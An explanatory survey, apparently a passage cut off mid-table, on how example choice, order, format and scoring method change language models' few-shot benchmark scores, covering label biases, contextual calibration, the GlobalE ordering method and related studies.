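# The brittleness of few-shot prompting: how example order, format and answer bias change a language model's score

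## What a few-shot prompt contains and how its answers are scored

A few-shot prompt shows a language model a handful of solved cases of a task and then an unsolved one to complete. To test a model, researchers pose hundreds or thousands of unsolved cases this way and publish the percentage it answers correctly. That percentage depends on the prompt as well as the model. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found in *Calibrate Before Use* that reordering four solved film reviews in a prompt could raise one model's accuracy from 54% to 93%.

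### A task posed as text to continue

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and GPT-3, the model in many of the early experiments, has a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens. After "The capital of France is", "Paris" may get most of the probability, with small amounts going to "a", "located" and thousands of others. The probabilities add up to 1. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that came next in a huge body of text.

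To get a longer text out of the model, software picks one token, appends it to the input and runs the model again. Under greedy decoding it always picks the most probable token; under sampling it draws one at random according to the probabilities. The same computation gives the probability of a whole phrase. If *x* is the prompt and the answer *a* consists of the tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₖ, then

P(*a* | *x*) = P(*a*₁ | *x*) × P(*a*₂ | *x*, *a*₁) × … × P(*a*ₖ | *x*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ₋₁)

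Few-shot prompts can also be used for tasks other than classifying film reviews. Before 2020, engineers usually turned a language model into a classifier by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of labelled cases and so changing its weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. Instead of fine-tuning it, they wrote the solved cases into the prompt. They credit the idea to earlier work on GPT-2, but GPT-2 had scored only 4% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, while GPT-3 scored 29.9%. On the quiz questions of TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with a zero-shot prompt, which contains no solved cases, 68.0% with one solved case and 71.2% with a few-shot prompt. The few-shot score was higher than that of any fine-tuned model that also had to answer without looking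 anything up.

The solved cases partly serve to show the model what form the answer should take. In the LAMBADA test, the model must produce the last word of a passage, but it has no indication that exactly one word is missing, so it gives some probability to longer continuations. Brown and colleagues rewrote the task as fill-in-the-blank with several solved cases, and accuracy rose to 86.4%, from 76.2% with none. With one solved case, accuracy was 72.5%. The zero-shot run used a different format, so these differences can't be attributed to the solved cases alone. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it met in training.

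Six years later, few-shot prompts are used mainly to test base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's September report, 17 of the 20 benchmarks for the base model include at least one solved case in the prompt, and one includes 25. According to Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, solved cases are used because a base model can have trouble inferring the task from a short prompt alone. They judged prompts by whether scores rose steadily during training, were clearly above chance and ranked models consistently. By these criteria, five solved cases beat none in 70% of comparisons on 26 small base models. Models trained to follow instructions are often tested with instructions alone. For mathematics, the prompt in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is a question followed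 by a request to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that few-shot prompts consistently made their reasoning model worse, and they recommend zero-shot prompts to its users. Some papers do not follow this division. *No Second Run* (2026) tests a base model zero-shot on all but two benchmarks, and *MobileMoE* (2026) uses the same settings, with up to 25 solved cases, for small models before and after instruction training.

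### The examples, their order and the format

Zhao and colleagues introduce the subject with this prompt:

```
Input: Subpar acting.
Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film.
Sentiment: Positive
Input: Amazing.
Sentiment:
```

The first two reviews are the examples, each an input paired with its answer. "Negative" and "Positive" are the labels, the words that stand for the two classes. The text breaks off after the last "Sentiment:" so that a label naturally comes next. The writer of such a prompt makes three choices, usually without much thought.

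One choice is which examples to use, and how many. The tester could have taken two other reviews, or two negative ones, or sixteen. DeepSeek tested the same two base models on AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, with no examples in the paper *DeepSeek-V4* and with three to five in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. Both models scored 1.3 points higher the second time, though other settings may also have changed. Brown and colleagues drew new examples at random for every test case, so their published score averaged lucky and unlucky draws together and didn't show how much the results varied between them. Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy separately for each fixed set of examples, which shows the differences.

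The examples in a prompt must also be put in some order. Two examples can be ordered in two ways, four in 24 and eight in 40,320. A person sorting reviews would learn nothing about the task from the order, but swapping two examples changes the model's computation, because the model processes text from left to right and its internal state at any token depends on what came before.

The format is the template around the reviews. It includes the field names, the colons, the line breaks, the choice of "Positive" over "good", and any description of the task at the top. Zhao and colleagues wrote 14 further formats for this task, including question-and-answer templates and imitations of web pages. For multiple-choice questions, the tester can list the options under letters and ask for a letter, or leave out the list and score each option's full text as a continuation of the question. Qian and colleagues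 call the second method the cloze formulation.

Many of these experiments use SST-2, a data set of sentences from film reviews. It comes from *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (2013), for which Socher, Perelygin and colleagues took 11,855 sentences from reviews on Rotten Tomatoes and had three people rate each sentence, and each phrase inside it, on a slider from very negative to very positive. The two-class version drops the neutral sentences and merges the strong and mild grades on either side. That leaves 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing, according to *Assessing State-of-the-Art Sentiment Models on State-of-the-Art Sentiment Datasets* (2017). *GLUE* (2018), a collection of nine language-understanding tests, includes this version under the name SST-2 and scores it on accuracy. The two classes are about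 equally common, so a model that guesses at random or always answers "Positive" scores about 50%. Socher and colleagues reached 85.4% in 2013, and Zhao and colleagues treat 93% as close to the best known result.

### Two ways to read off an answer

The tester also has to decide what counts as the model's answer. Likelihood scoring compares the probabilities of the labels as the next token and picks the most probable label, even if other tokens are more probable. Generation scoring has the model write an answer, then either matches the text against the correct label or has a person or another model judge it.

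The two can give different results for the same model. The probabilities below are invented. Each row is a new review placed at the end of the prompt above, and the model generates its answer with greedy decoding.

| Review | Right label | P(Positive) | P(Negative) | Likeliest other token | Likelihood scoring | Generation scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazing. | Positive | 0.30 | 0.12 | Great (0.35) | Positive, right | Great, wrong |
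| Two hours of nothing. | Negative | 0.10 | 0.55 | Bad (0.08) | Negative, right | Negative, right |
| I wanted my money back. | Negative | 0.22 | 0.28 | Angry (0.31) | Negative, right | Angry, wrong |
| Better than its trailer. | Positive | 0.20 | 0.26 | Mixed (0.33) | Negative, wrong | Mixed, wrong |

This model scores 75% under likelihood scoring but 25% under generation scoring with strict matching, which is well below chance even though the model confused the two classes only once. A lenient judge who accepts "Great" for Positive and "Angry" for Negative would raise the second score to 75%. When every label is a single token and decoding is greedy, strict matching can never give a higher score than likelihood scoring, because a label that is the most probable token is also the most probable label. Generation scoring can give a higher score when the model writes out some reasoning first,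 because likelihood scoring measures the label probabilities before any of that reasoning exists.

When options are longer than one token, a tester can compute likelihood scores in several ways. Multiplying the token probabilities favours short options, because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1. For example (with invented figures again), a one-token option with probability 0.20 beats a four-token option whose tokens each have probability 0.60, because the longer option's total is 0.60⁴, or about 0.13. If the scores are averaged per token, the longer option wins by 0.60 to 0.20. Brown and colleagues used the per-token average for most tasks. On three data sets they instead divided each option's probability by its probability after a bare "Answer:", which corrects for options that are likely whatever the question. They chose this method because it scored better on the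 development set, the labelled cases they kept apart from the test for such decisions. Qian and colleagues also consider dividing the logarithm of the probability by the number of characters.

The choice between likelihood and generation scoring often depends on the kind of model. *DataOrchestra* (2026) uses likelihood scoring for general benchmarks because models early in training are poor at following instructions. For science and mathematics benchmarks that require free-form answers, it uses few-shot prompts with generation scoring. Both methods are reasonable, but a model's score can vary widely with the setup. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) varied option order, format and scoring method together, and one model's scores ranged from 31% to 89%.

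Both methods also leave the question in the prompt. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) removed it by turning each question and option into a plain statement, then had 95 models rank the statements by probability. Accuracy rose much more slowly with model size on this test than on prompted answers. Ordinary likelihood scoring of the options behaved like prompting, so ranking statements is better thought of as a different test.

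### Measuring how far a score moves

Suppose a tester writes five prompts for SST-2 and one model scores 54, 70, 82, 88 and 91% with them (invented figures). The mean accuracy is 77%. The standard deviation over prompts measures how far a typical prompt lies from that mean. With *n* prompts, accuracies *A*ᵢ and mean *m*, it is

*s* = √( Σ(*A*ᵢ − *m*)² / (*n* − 1) )

which comes to about 15 points here. The spread is the highest accuracy minus the lowest, 37 points.

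Spread is the easiest of these measures to understand and also the easiest to misread. It depends only on the highest and lowest scores, so adding prompts can widen it but never narrow it. A tester who tries 500 formats will therefore tend to report a larger spread than one who tries ten on the same model. The standard deviation uses every prompt's score and doesn't systematically grow as prompts are added, but it doesn't show whether the variation comes from one very bad prompt or from general scatter.

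None of these measures can tell whether a change of prompt alters the comparison between models. If a new format costs every model ten points, the scores move and the ranking stays put. Rank correlation covers this case. Kendall's τ, a common version, goes through every pair of models and checks whether two prompts, or two scoring methods, put the pair in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / (all pairs)

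τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If four models rank A, B, C, D with one prompt and B, A, C, D with another, five of the six pairs keep their order and τ is 0.67. Qian and colleagues compared six small Norwegian models under two reasonable test set-ups and got a τ of −0.6. If there were no ties, 12 of the 15 pairs changed order. Spearman's ρ, another common measure of rank correlation, is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on the models' ranks instead of their scores.

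The word "calibration" has two meanings in this area. In work on few-shot prompts, it usually means removing a bias towards certain answers. Zhao and colleagues compare the model to a weighing scale that needs zeroing before use. If the prompt makes "Positive" more likely for every review, one estimates that shift and corrects for it. In statistics, and in most writing about how well models can judge their own answers, calibration means that stated confidence matches actual accuracy, so about 80% of the answers given with 80% probability are right. A model can be calibrated in either sense without being calibrated in the other. For example, a model might choose each label equally often on a balanced test and get 80% of both classes right, but give its chosen label a probability of 99% every time. It has no bias towards either label, but its confidence is far higher than its accuracy.

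## Measurements of answer bias, and the correction called contextual calibration

If a prompt biases a model strongly enough towards one label, the model's score on a balanced set of good and bad reviews falls to about 50%, even when it can tell them apart. Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021 that this kind of bias causes GPT-3's unstable scores. They tested GPT-3 with 2.7, 13 and 175 billion weights, and GPT-2 with 1.5 billion, on classifying texts, recalling facts and extracting details from sentences.

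The swing from 54.3% to 93.4% on film reviews came from the smallest GPT-3. Zhao and colleagues drew ten sets of four examples from SST-2 and ran each set in all 24 orders. The order mattered as much as the choice of examples, and sometimes more. It mattered even with two examples. A negative review followed by a positive one gave 88.5%, and the reverse order gave 51.3%. Using a larger model didn't reliably reduce the variation. Across five sets of four examples, the standard deviation on SST-2 fell from 10.2 points for the smallest GPT-3 to 3.3 for the largest, but on AGNews, a task of sorting news stories into four topics, it rose from 8.3 to 10.9.

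### Three biases in GPT-3's answers

Majority-label bias is a model's tendency to choose the label that occurs most often among the examples. In the extreme case, a prompt with a single example, the model often repeated that example's label. On DBPedia, a set of texts on 14 equally common topics, the smallest GPT-3 scored 36.0% with no examples and 25.9% with one. The bias also appeared in LAMA, a test of factual recall in which the model completes sentences such as "Obama was born in". With four examples, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the example answers, though a repeat was correct only 24.7% of the time.

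Recency bias is the model's tendency to answer with the labels nearest the end of the prompt. With two Positive examples followed by two Negative ones, the model answered Negative most of the time, even though the labels were balanced. With three Positive examples followed by one Negative, nearly 90% of its answers were Negative, so recency can outweigh a three-to-one majority. In the recall test, the model repeated the first and second example answers about 8 percentage points too often each, the third 14 points and the fourth 16.

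Common-token bias is a model's tendency to choose words that were frequent in its training text. On DBPedia, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the 14 labels, the correlation between a word's frequency on the web and how often the model chose it was 0.67. This suggests a link, but 14 labels is a small sample, and word frequency probably doesn't fully explain the preference for "book". Some of the gap may come from overlapping classes. *kNN Prompting* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a DBPedia text about a novelist that belongs under "artist" but is easily mistaken for "book" because it mentions the novelist's books.

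The biases can also cancel each other out. In the two-example prompts above, the score collapsed only when the Negative example came last. Recency bias alone should have lowered the score for both orders, by producing too many Positive answers in one and too many Negative answers in the other. Presumably the model already leaned towards Negative for some other reason, and a Positive example at the end offset this.

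Zhao and colleagues found that the biases together usually amount to a simple shift in the probabilities. With one SST-2 prompt, the model misclassified many negative reviews because it gave them a Positive probability above 50%. It still ranked the reviews well, so moving the cut-off from 50% to 68% would have made it 94% accurate on the development set.

### Contextual calibration, step by step

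Labelled reviews were needed to find the 68% figure, but few-shot prompting is meant to work with only a handful. Contextual calibration estimates the shift without any extra labelled reviews. The tester keeps the prompt unchanged, puts a text with no content, such as "N/A", where the new review would go, and records the probability of each label, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Since "N/A" expresses no opinion of a film, any preference for one label must come from the prompt or the model's training. With the two-example prompt quoted earlier ("Subpar acting", "Beautiful film"), GPT-3 scored "N/A" as 61.8% Positive and 38.2% Negative.

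The correction starts from a standard formula for adjusting a classifier's output:

**q** = softmax(**Wp** + **b**)

Here **p** is the list of label probabilities for a real review, **W** is a matrix, **b** is a list of offsets, and softmax turns the resulting scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 without changing their order. Normally one would fit **W** and **b** to labelled data. Zhao and colleagues instead set

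**W** = diag(**p**_cf)⁻¹ and **b** = 0

where **p**_cf holds the label probabilities for the content-free input. This matrix has 1/**p**_cf on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying by it divides each label's probability by the probability that the same label got for "N/A". The label with the largest result is the answer.

If GPT-3 scores a review as 60% Positive with this prompt, the uncorrected answer is Positive. After the correction, Positive gets 0.600/0.618 = 0.97 and Negative gets 0.400/0.382 = 1.05, so the answer is Negative. A review scored 70% Positive gets 1.13 against 0.79 and stays Positive. With two labels, the correction simply moves the cut-off for Positive from 50% to 61.8%. It doesn't change how the model ranks reviews from most to least positive, so it can't fix a bad ranking.

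The bias depends on the examples, their order and the format, so the tester has to repeat the "N/A" step for every new prompt. Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three inputs: "N/A", an empty string and the marker that some models use for a hidden word. For the recall test, they used inputs such as "N/A was born in" and corrected the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, but only for the first token of the answer.

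### Where the correction helped GPT-3

These are some of their results. Where the prompt has examples, the accuracies are averages over five random sets.

| Task | GPT-3 size | Examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews (news topics) | 175 billion | 4 | 61.0% | 85.9% |
| DBPedia (14 topics) | 175 billion | 0 | 22.0% | 59.7% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2.7 billion | 8 | 54.0% | 82.0% |
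| SST-2 (film reviews) | 175 billion | 8 | 95.6% | 95.3% |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 175 billion | 8 | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| ATIS (departure dates in flight requests) | 13 billion | 1 | 97.9% | 95.5% |

The large gains from calibration came where the uncorrected model did badly. The largest GPT-3 was already above 95% accuracy on SST-2, so there was little room for improvement. But low accuracy doesn't guarantee a gain, as the RTE results show, because a model can be wrong for reasons other than answer bias.

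In most cases, calibration also made scores vary less between sets of examples. For the AGNews result in the table, the standard deviation fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. For the smallest GPT-3 on SST-2 with four examples, it fell only from 10.2 to 7.8, and on TREC, where the task is to sort questions into six types, it rose from 11.5 to 13.2.

Xu and colleagues tested contextual calibration as a baseline for their own method, using a GPT-2 model on six classification tasks. With two examples per class, calibration raised average accuracy from 57.2% to 65.1%. With eight per class, it made hardly any difference (63.3% and 63.8%).

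The choice of empty input has a large effect on accuracy. On SST-2 with one example, accuracy was 66.5% before calibration, 69.1% when the empty input was the word "the", 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.4% with "the man." Zhao and colleagues chose their set of three empty inputs because it did best on AGNews, which slightly inflates the AGNews results. The effect is probably small, since AGNews accuracy with no examples was 48.5% without calibration, 64.5% with "N/A" alone and 66.5% with all three.

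### When an empty input should not score all labels equally

The method assumes that an unbiased model would give every label the same probability for "N/A". That is reasonable for Positive and Negative. But if the labels include "neutral", then "neutral" is a sensible answer for a text with no content, and calibration penalises that answer. *LAMPO* (2024) makes this objection and extends it to hate speech detection, where an empty text is "non-hate".

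On tasks with two input texts, "N/A" can itself create a bias, which calibration then corrects for. In QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", they match word for word, and *Batch Calibration* (2023) reports that this match pushes the model towards "entailment", the label for a sentence that does contain the answer. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts, which also captures any bias that comes from the subject's vocabulary.

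A better stand-in doesn't help when the true classes are unequal in size. Suppose 90% of the reviews in a collection are positive, and one review uses wording that is twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is positive are the prior odds of 9 to 1 multiplied by the evidence from the wording, ½, which gives 4.5 to 1, or 82%, so the best guess is Positive. A correction that treats both labels as equally likely before the review is read leaves only the evidence, 1 to 2, and the answer becomes Negative. Over the whole collection, a calibrated model that gets 80% of each class right scores 80%, while always answering "Positive" scores 90%.

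*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023), which moves the cut-off in a similar way, states that its assumption of equally common classes fails in many realistic cases. A tester who knows the true proportions can multiply them back in, but the prompt doesn't contain them. The problem hardly arises on SST-2, where the classes are close to balanced.

### Label bias in later models

Accuracy is an indirect measure of bias, since it also depends on how hard the task is. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, compared the accuracy on each class instead. They divided the standard deviation of the class accuracies by the overall accuracy, which gives 0 for a model that does equally well on every class. If a model gets 90% of one class right and 30% of another, equally common class, its overall accuracy is 60% and the standard deviation is 30 points, so it scores 0.5.

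Reif and Schwartz tested ten models from the Llama-2, Mistral and Falcon families, with 7 to 40 billion weights, on 279 tasks. With two examples or none, base models scored around 0.9 on their measure of bias, and instruction-trained models scored 0.6 or more. Eight examples lowered the score to about 0.4, and further examples made little difference. Contextual calibration improved accuracy little or not at all, and it made the bias substantially worse in the instruction-trained models. Reif and Schwartz suspect that this is because placeholder strings rarely appear in such models' training data. They got better results by estimating the bias from the prompt's own examples, removing each one in turn and asking the model to label it.

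Majority-label bias looked much weaker than in GPT-3. On 197 two-class tasks with eight examples, an uneven mix of labels made little difference on average unless one label had at most one example.

In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) tested contextual calibration on the base model Llama 3.1 8B. With two examples in the prompt, calibration raised accuracy on yes/no arithmetic questions from 74.2% to 86.0%. On four-option exam questions from MMLU, it lowered accuracy by 9.5 to 14 points, depending on the subject, because it turned the model's mild preference among the letters A to D into a strong one. When Bhatt and Ivanova estimated the bias from 100 real questions instead of an empty input, with each letter correct equally often, MMLU accuracy changed by less than a point. The empty input therefore seems to have caused the drop. In the instruction-trained version of the model, calibration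 lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 1.7 points.

Their yes/no results also don't fit a simple recency rule. Each prompt has a "No" example followed by a "Yes" example, yet the 12 models they tested leaned moderately towards "No".

Answer bias can still be large on a particular task. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to judge another model's answers to questions about videos, with Yes for accept and No for reject. They kept the same 200 answers and changed only the four examples in the judge's prompt. Human graders accepted 56.5% of the answers. The judge accepted about 55% with two Yes and two No examples, 58.0% with one Yes and three No, and 86.0% with three Yes and one No. On a second set of videos, using three Yes examples and one No again raised the judge's acceptance rate, to 83.0%, compared with 63.5% for human graders.

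Tilting the examples towards Yes inflated the score, but tilting them equally towards No had no effect. Ahmad and colleagues think the judge was already biased towards accepting. But they had only one set of examples skewed each way, and the Yes-heavy set also had a different mix of question types, so the asymmetry needs to be tested again with more sets.

### Attention heads that favour and oppose the last label

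All these studies infer bias from a model's answers. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, looked for the bias's source inside the base models Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They studied attention heads, of which Qwen3-4B has 1,152. These components assign weights to the earlier tokens in a text and copy information from some of them to the current one.

Many of Gao and Gao's prompts use made-up labels, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after unpleasant ones, so that the model has to infer what the labels mean from the examples. Some heads in the middle layers store the class of each example sentence at the label that follows it. When the model processes the new sentence, about ninety heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, attend to the labels whose stored class matches and copy them towards the output.

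They measured each head's effect on the margin, which is the natural logarithm of the right label's probability minus the natural logarithm of the wrong label's. The margin is measured in nats. A change of one nat multiplies or divides the odds by 2.7, so a label at 60% would go to 80% or to 36%. They switched a head off by replacing its output with its average over many prompts, and compared each result with the effect of switching off random heads in the same layers. In Qwen3-4B, switching off twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while switching off twenty random heads made almost no difference.

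The reader heads have a recency bias. Other things equal, their attention scores give the last label roughly 1.6 to 2.3 times as much weight as the first. Another 24 heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, reduce the model's tendency to choose whichever label came last. Switching off the brakes raised the average margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads, but it also left the model favouring the most recent label. The brakes therefore lower the model's confidence in its answers and make those answers less dependent on the order of the examples.

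With twelve examples, the effects of the two groups cancel on average, and shuffling the examples left the mean margin unchanged. But on half of the prompts, shuffling moved the margin by more than one nat. The average margin on twelve-example prompts in Qwen3-4B was 0.68 nats, so a shift of that size in the wrong direction is enough to turn a typical right answer into a wrong one. An average over many shuffled prompts would not show these shifts.

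This is a plausible mechanism for the recency bias in GPT-3, but nobody has shown that GPT-3 has the same heads. The account covers small base models, short sentences, a choice between two labels and at most twelve examples. Gao and Gao did find readers and brakes in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The heads they had identified in the base version of Qwen3-4B still accounted for most of the effect in the instruction-trained version. They don't know how training produces the brakes. They expected further training on prompts with many examples, where recency does more damage, to strengthen them, but after 400 steps the brakes were no stronger than in a model trained on prompts with few examples.

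## Experiments that change only the order of the examples

Shuffling the examples can change individual answers without changing the test score, if as many answers become right as become wrong. To measure how much order alone changes the score, a tester has to rerun the whole test with each order, keeping the examples and format fixed. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues did this in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021), using GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters.

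Lu and colleagues took four labelled film reviews from SST-2, two positive and two negative, and tried all 24 orders. With some orders a model was more than 85% accurate, and with others the same model was close to 50%. GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters passed 90%, which they compare to the performance of models trained on more than 60,000 labelled examples.

They then ran eleven classification tasks with five random sets of examples, 24 orders per set and 256 test cases per task. The largest GPT-3 was too expensive for the full design, so they ran it on two sets, with 12 orders of each.

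### Larger models, more examples and transfer between models

The table compares SST-2 with Subj, a task in which the model decides whether a sentence is subjective or objective. Guessing scores about 50% on both tasks.

| Model | SST-2, mean | SST-2, standard deviation | Subj, mean | Subj, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1 billion | 58.9% | 7.8 | 52.1% | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, 0.3 billion | 61.0% | 13.2 | 54.4% | 7.9 |
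| GPT-2, 0.8 billion | 74.5% | 10.3 | 56.4% | 9.1 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 66.8% | 10.8 | 59.7% | 10.4 |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion | 78.0% | 10.7 | 49.1% | 2.9 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 93.9% | 0.6 | 71.2% | 7.3 |

The runs behind these standard deviations used different examples as well as different orders, so the figures don't isolate the effect of order. They do show that increasing model size removed the instability on film reviews but not on Subj. A small standard deviation can also reflect poor performance. The smallest GPT-2 had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points on Subj because it was close to guessing with every prompt.

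More examples didn't solve the problem in the GPT-2 models. Average accuracy rose, but the variation between orders stayed large and sometimes grew.

A tester also can't find a good order on one model and reuse it on another. One order scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion-weight version. Across all 24 orders, the rank correlation between the scores of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights and GPT-3 with 175 billion was 0.05. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the largest model's score hardly varied on SST-2. One review out of 256 is worth 0.4 points, so a couple of reviews could decide where an order ranked.

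Lu and colleagues also looked at whether the order of the labels alone could explain which prompts work well. Two positive and two negative examples can form six label patterns, such as Positive, Positive, Negative, Negative. The patterns that worked well for one model didn't reliably work for others. If recency bias were the only cause and equally strong in every model, the same patterns should have done badly in all of them.

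Most of the bad orders made the model give one label far too often. Contextual calibration should help with this bias, and it raised accuracy a lot on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, but scores still varied widely between orders. Either the empty input gives a poor estimate of the bias for some orders, or some orders also make the model worse at telling positive reviews from negative ones.

### GlobalE, a way to choose an order without labels

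Someone with a few hundred labelled reviews could test all 24 orders and keep the best. Lu and colleagues wanted a method that needs no labels beyond the four in the prompt. Their better-performing method, GlobalE (short for global entropy), treats lopsided answers as a sign that an order may perform poorly.

The tester first gives the model the four examples in each of their 24 possible orders and lets it continue the text. Because the prompt is a list of labelled reviews, the model tends to write another labelled review. The tester pools these new reviews and discards their labels, which may be wrong. The reviews then serve as unlabelled test cases, so the tester doesn't have to collect any.

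Next, the model classifies every one of these invented reviews under each order. For each order, the tester counts the share *p*ᵥ of reviews that received label *v* and computes the entropy of those shares:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵥ ln *p*ᵥ

Entropy is highest when the model uses all labels equally often. If an order leads to 95% Positive and 5% Negative answers, *H* is 0.20, while an even split gives 0.69, the maximum for two labels. The tester keeps the orders with the highest entropy. Lu and colleagues kept the top four of the 24 orders and reported their average accuracy.

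For the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on SST-2, GlobalE raised accuracy from 66.8% to 81.8%. The four best orders, identified using the true labels, averaged 86.1%, so GlobalE recovered most of the possible gain. Splitting the four examples in half and using one half to test prompts built from the other reached only 71.4%. Over all tasks and models, GlobalE improved accuracy by an average of 13% of its starting value. The largest GPT-3 gained less, with accuracy staying at 93.9% on SST-2, rising from 71.2% to 76.3% on Subj, and falling from 54.4% to 53.2% on a five-grade version of the film-review task.

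A model can give a balanced mix of answers and still be wrong. On a test where half the reviews are positive, a model that labeled every review incorrectly would get the maximum entropy and 0% accuracy, and random guessing would get about the same entropy. But GlobalE can rule out orders that make the model give one answer almost every time. If the model answers Positive 95% of the time on that test, its accuracy can't exceed 55%. The method worked on GPT-2 because so many of the bad orders had this bias.

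GlobalE also relies on the invented reviews being balanced. If the model wrote nine positive reviews for every negative one, perfect answers would have an entropy of 0.33, and GlobalE would rank them below coin flips. Contextual calibration has a similar problem when the classes are unequal.

### Order effects in newer models

*PLR* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) reran GlobalE on two instruction-trained models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. With four examples, average accuracy over five classification tasks stayed at about 71.2% for Qwen and rose from 70.7% to 71.7% for Llama. This may not be a fair test, because the paper describes GlobalE as favouring orders that make the model consistently confident, which is different from favouring orders that divide its answers evenly.

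Their other results are easier to interpret. They also sampled random orders, chose the best one on labelled validation cases and measured it on separate test cases. On film reviews, this hardly helped: Qwen went from 90.2% to 90.9% and Llama from 91.3% to 91.5%. On Subj, Qwen rose from 65.9% to 71.5% and Llama from 79.8% to 85.6%. The largest GPT-3, a much larger model from several years earlier, showed the same contrast between the two tasks. More examples didn't remove the effect on Subj. With 32 examples, a more elaborate search for good orders raised Qwen's accuracy from 79.2% to 86.8%.

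In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of reordering examples with the effect of replacing them. They tested open models with 0.5 billion to 27 billion weights, and the small commercial model GPT-5 nano, on classification tasks and mathematics problems. For each task, they drew 10 sets of examples, put each set in 10 different orders, and scored each of the 100 resulting prompts on 500 questions.

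In this grid, the standard deviation over the 10 orders of one set, averaged over the sets, measures the effect of order. The standard deviation over the 10 sets with the order held fixed, averaged over the orders, measures the effect of the examples. To define "the same order" for sets with different examples, Li and colleagues first sorted each set by label and alphabetically, then applied the same rearrangement of positions to every set.

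Accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about 2.0 points when the order of the examples changed, and 2.3 points when the examples themselves changed. The two effects were nearly equal on classification tasks, but the choice of examples mattered more on the mathematics problems.

Chance may account for some of those two points. Suppose two orders are equally accurate in the long run, but on 10% of the questions the model answers correctly with one order and not the other. On a 500-question test, the difference between their scores would then have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points from chance alone, and the scores of a group of such orders would have a standard deviation of about one point.

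A few effects were much larger than the average. Gemma-3 27B, the largest open model in the study, had a standard deviation below one point on five of seven tasks but 5.3 points on MMLU. Llama 3.1 8B varied by 1.0 point on AGNews and 8.8 on DBPedia. On DBPedia, Llama averaged 32.6% over 128 random orders, while the order that did best on 1,000 development questions scored 63.7% on the test. Chance can't explain a gap that large on questions that weren't used to choose the order. On the same task, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 77.4%, and its best order from development scored 79.5%.

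GPT-5 nano was no steadier than the open models. Reordering the examples moved its scores by 2.3 points, slightly more than replacing them did (2.0). On DBPedia, reordering moved its scores by 6.1 points. Li and colleagues didn't test the full-size GPT-5 or any other full-size frontier model, so their averages are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

Good orders didn't transfer between tasks in their study, much as they hadn't transferred between models in 2021. The order that worked best on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, gave 14.5% accuracy on the harder MATH problems, compared with 14.8% for an average order.

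*MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), which covers the detection of defamatory offences, also finds large differences between models. Order had the largest effect on EuroLLM 22B and only a slight effect on the small Gemma-4 E4B. For most of the models, order mattered mainly when the prompt contained equal numbers of examples from each class.

### Prompts with dozens or thousands of examples

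Newer models can read prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples, which makes a random order safer in classification. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, shuffled the examples for five classification tasks and counted how many answers changed. With 1,000 examples, shuffling changed less than half as many answers as with 10. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) compares random orders with orders that put the examples most similar to the new case first or last. In classification, all three orders scored between 53.4% and 53.9%, a difference within the noise.

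Even with many examples, an unusual order can lower accuracy. When Bertsch and colleagues grouped 1,169 examples by label, accuracy on a task with 151 classes fell by 25.7 points. A random shuffle of that many examples almost always mixes the classes well, which may be part of the reason random orders give similar scores.

In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern when the examples include worked solutions. They put the same examples in five random orders and measured the standard deviation of accuracy. As they added examples, it stayed low in classification but grew in mathematics and in questions about detective stories.

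They repeated the mathematics experiment with newly drawn examples. These are the standard deviations, in points, for prompts with the solutions supplied by the data set:

| Model and task | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 90 or 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
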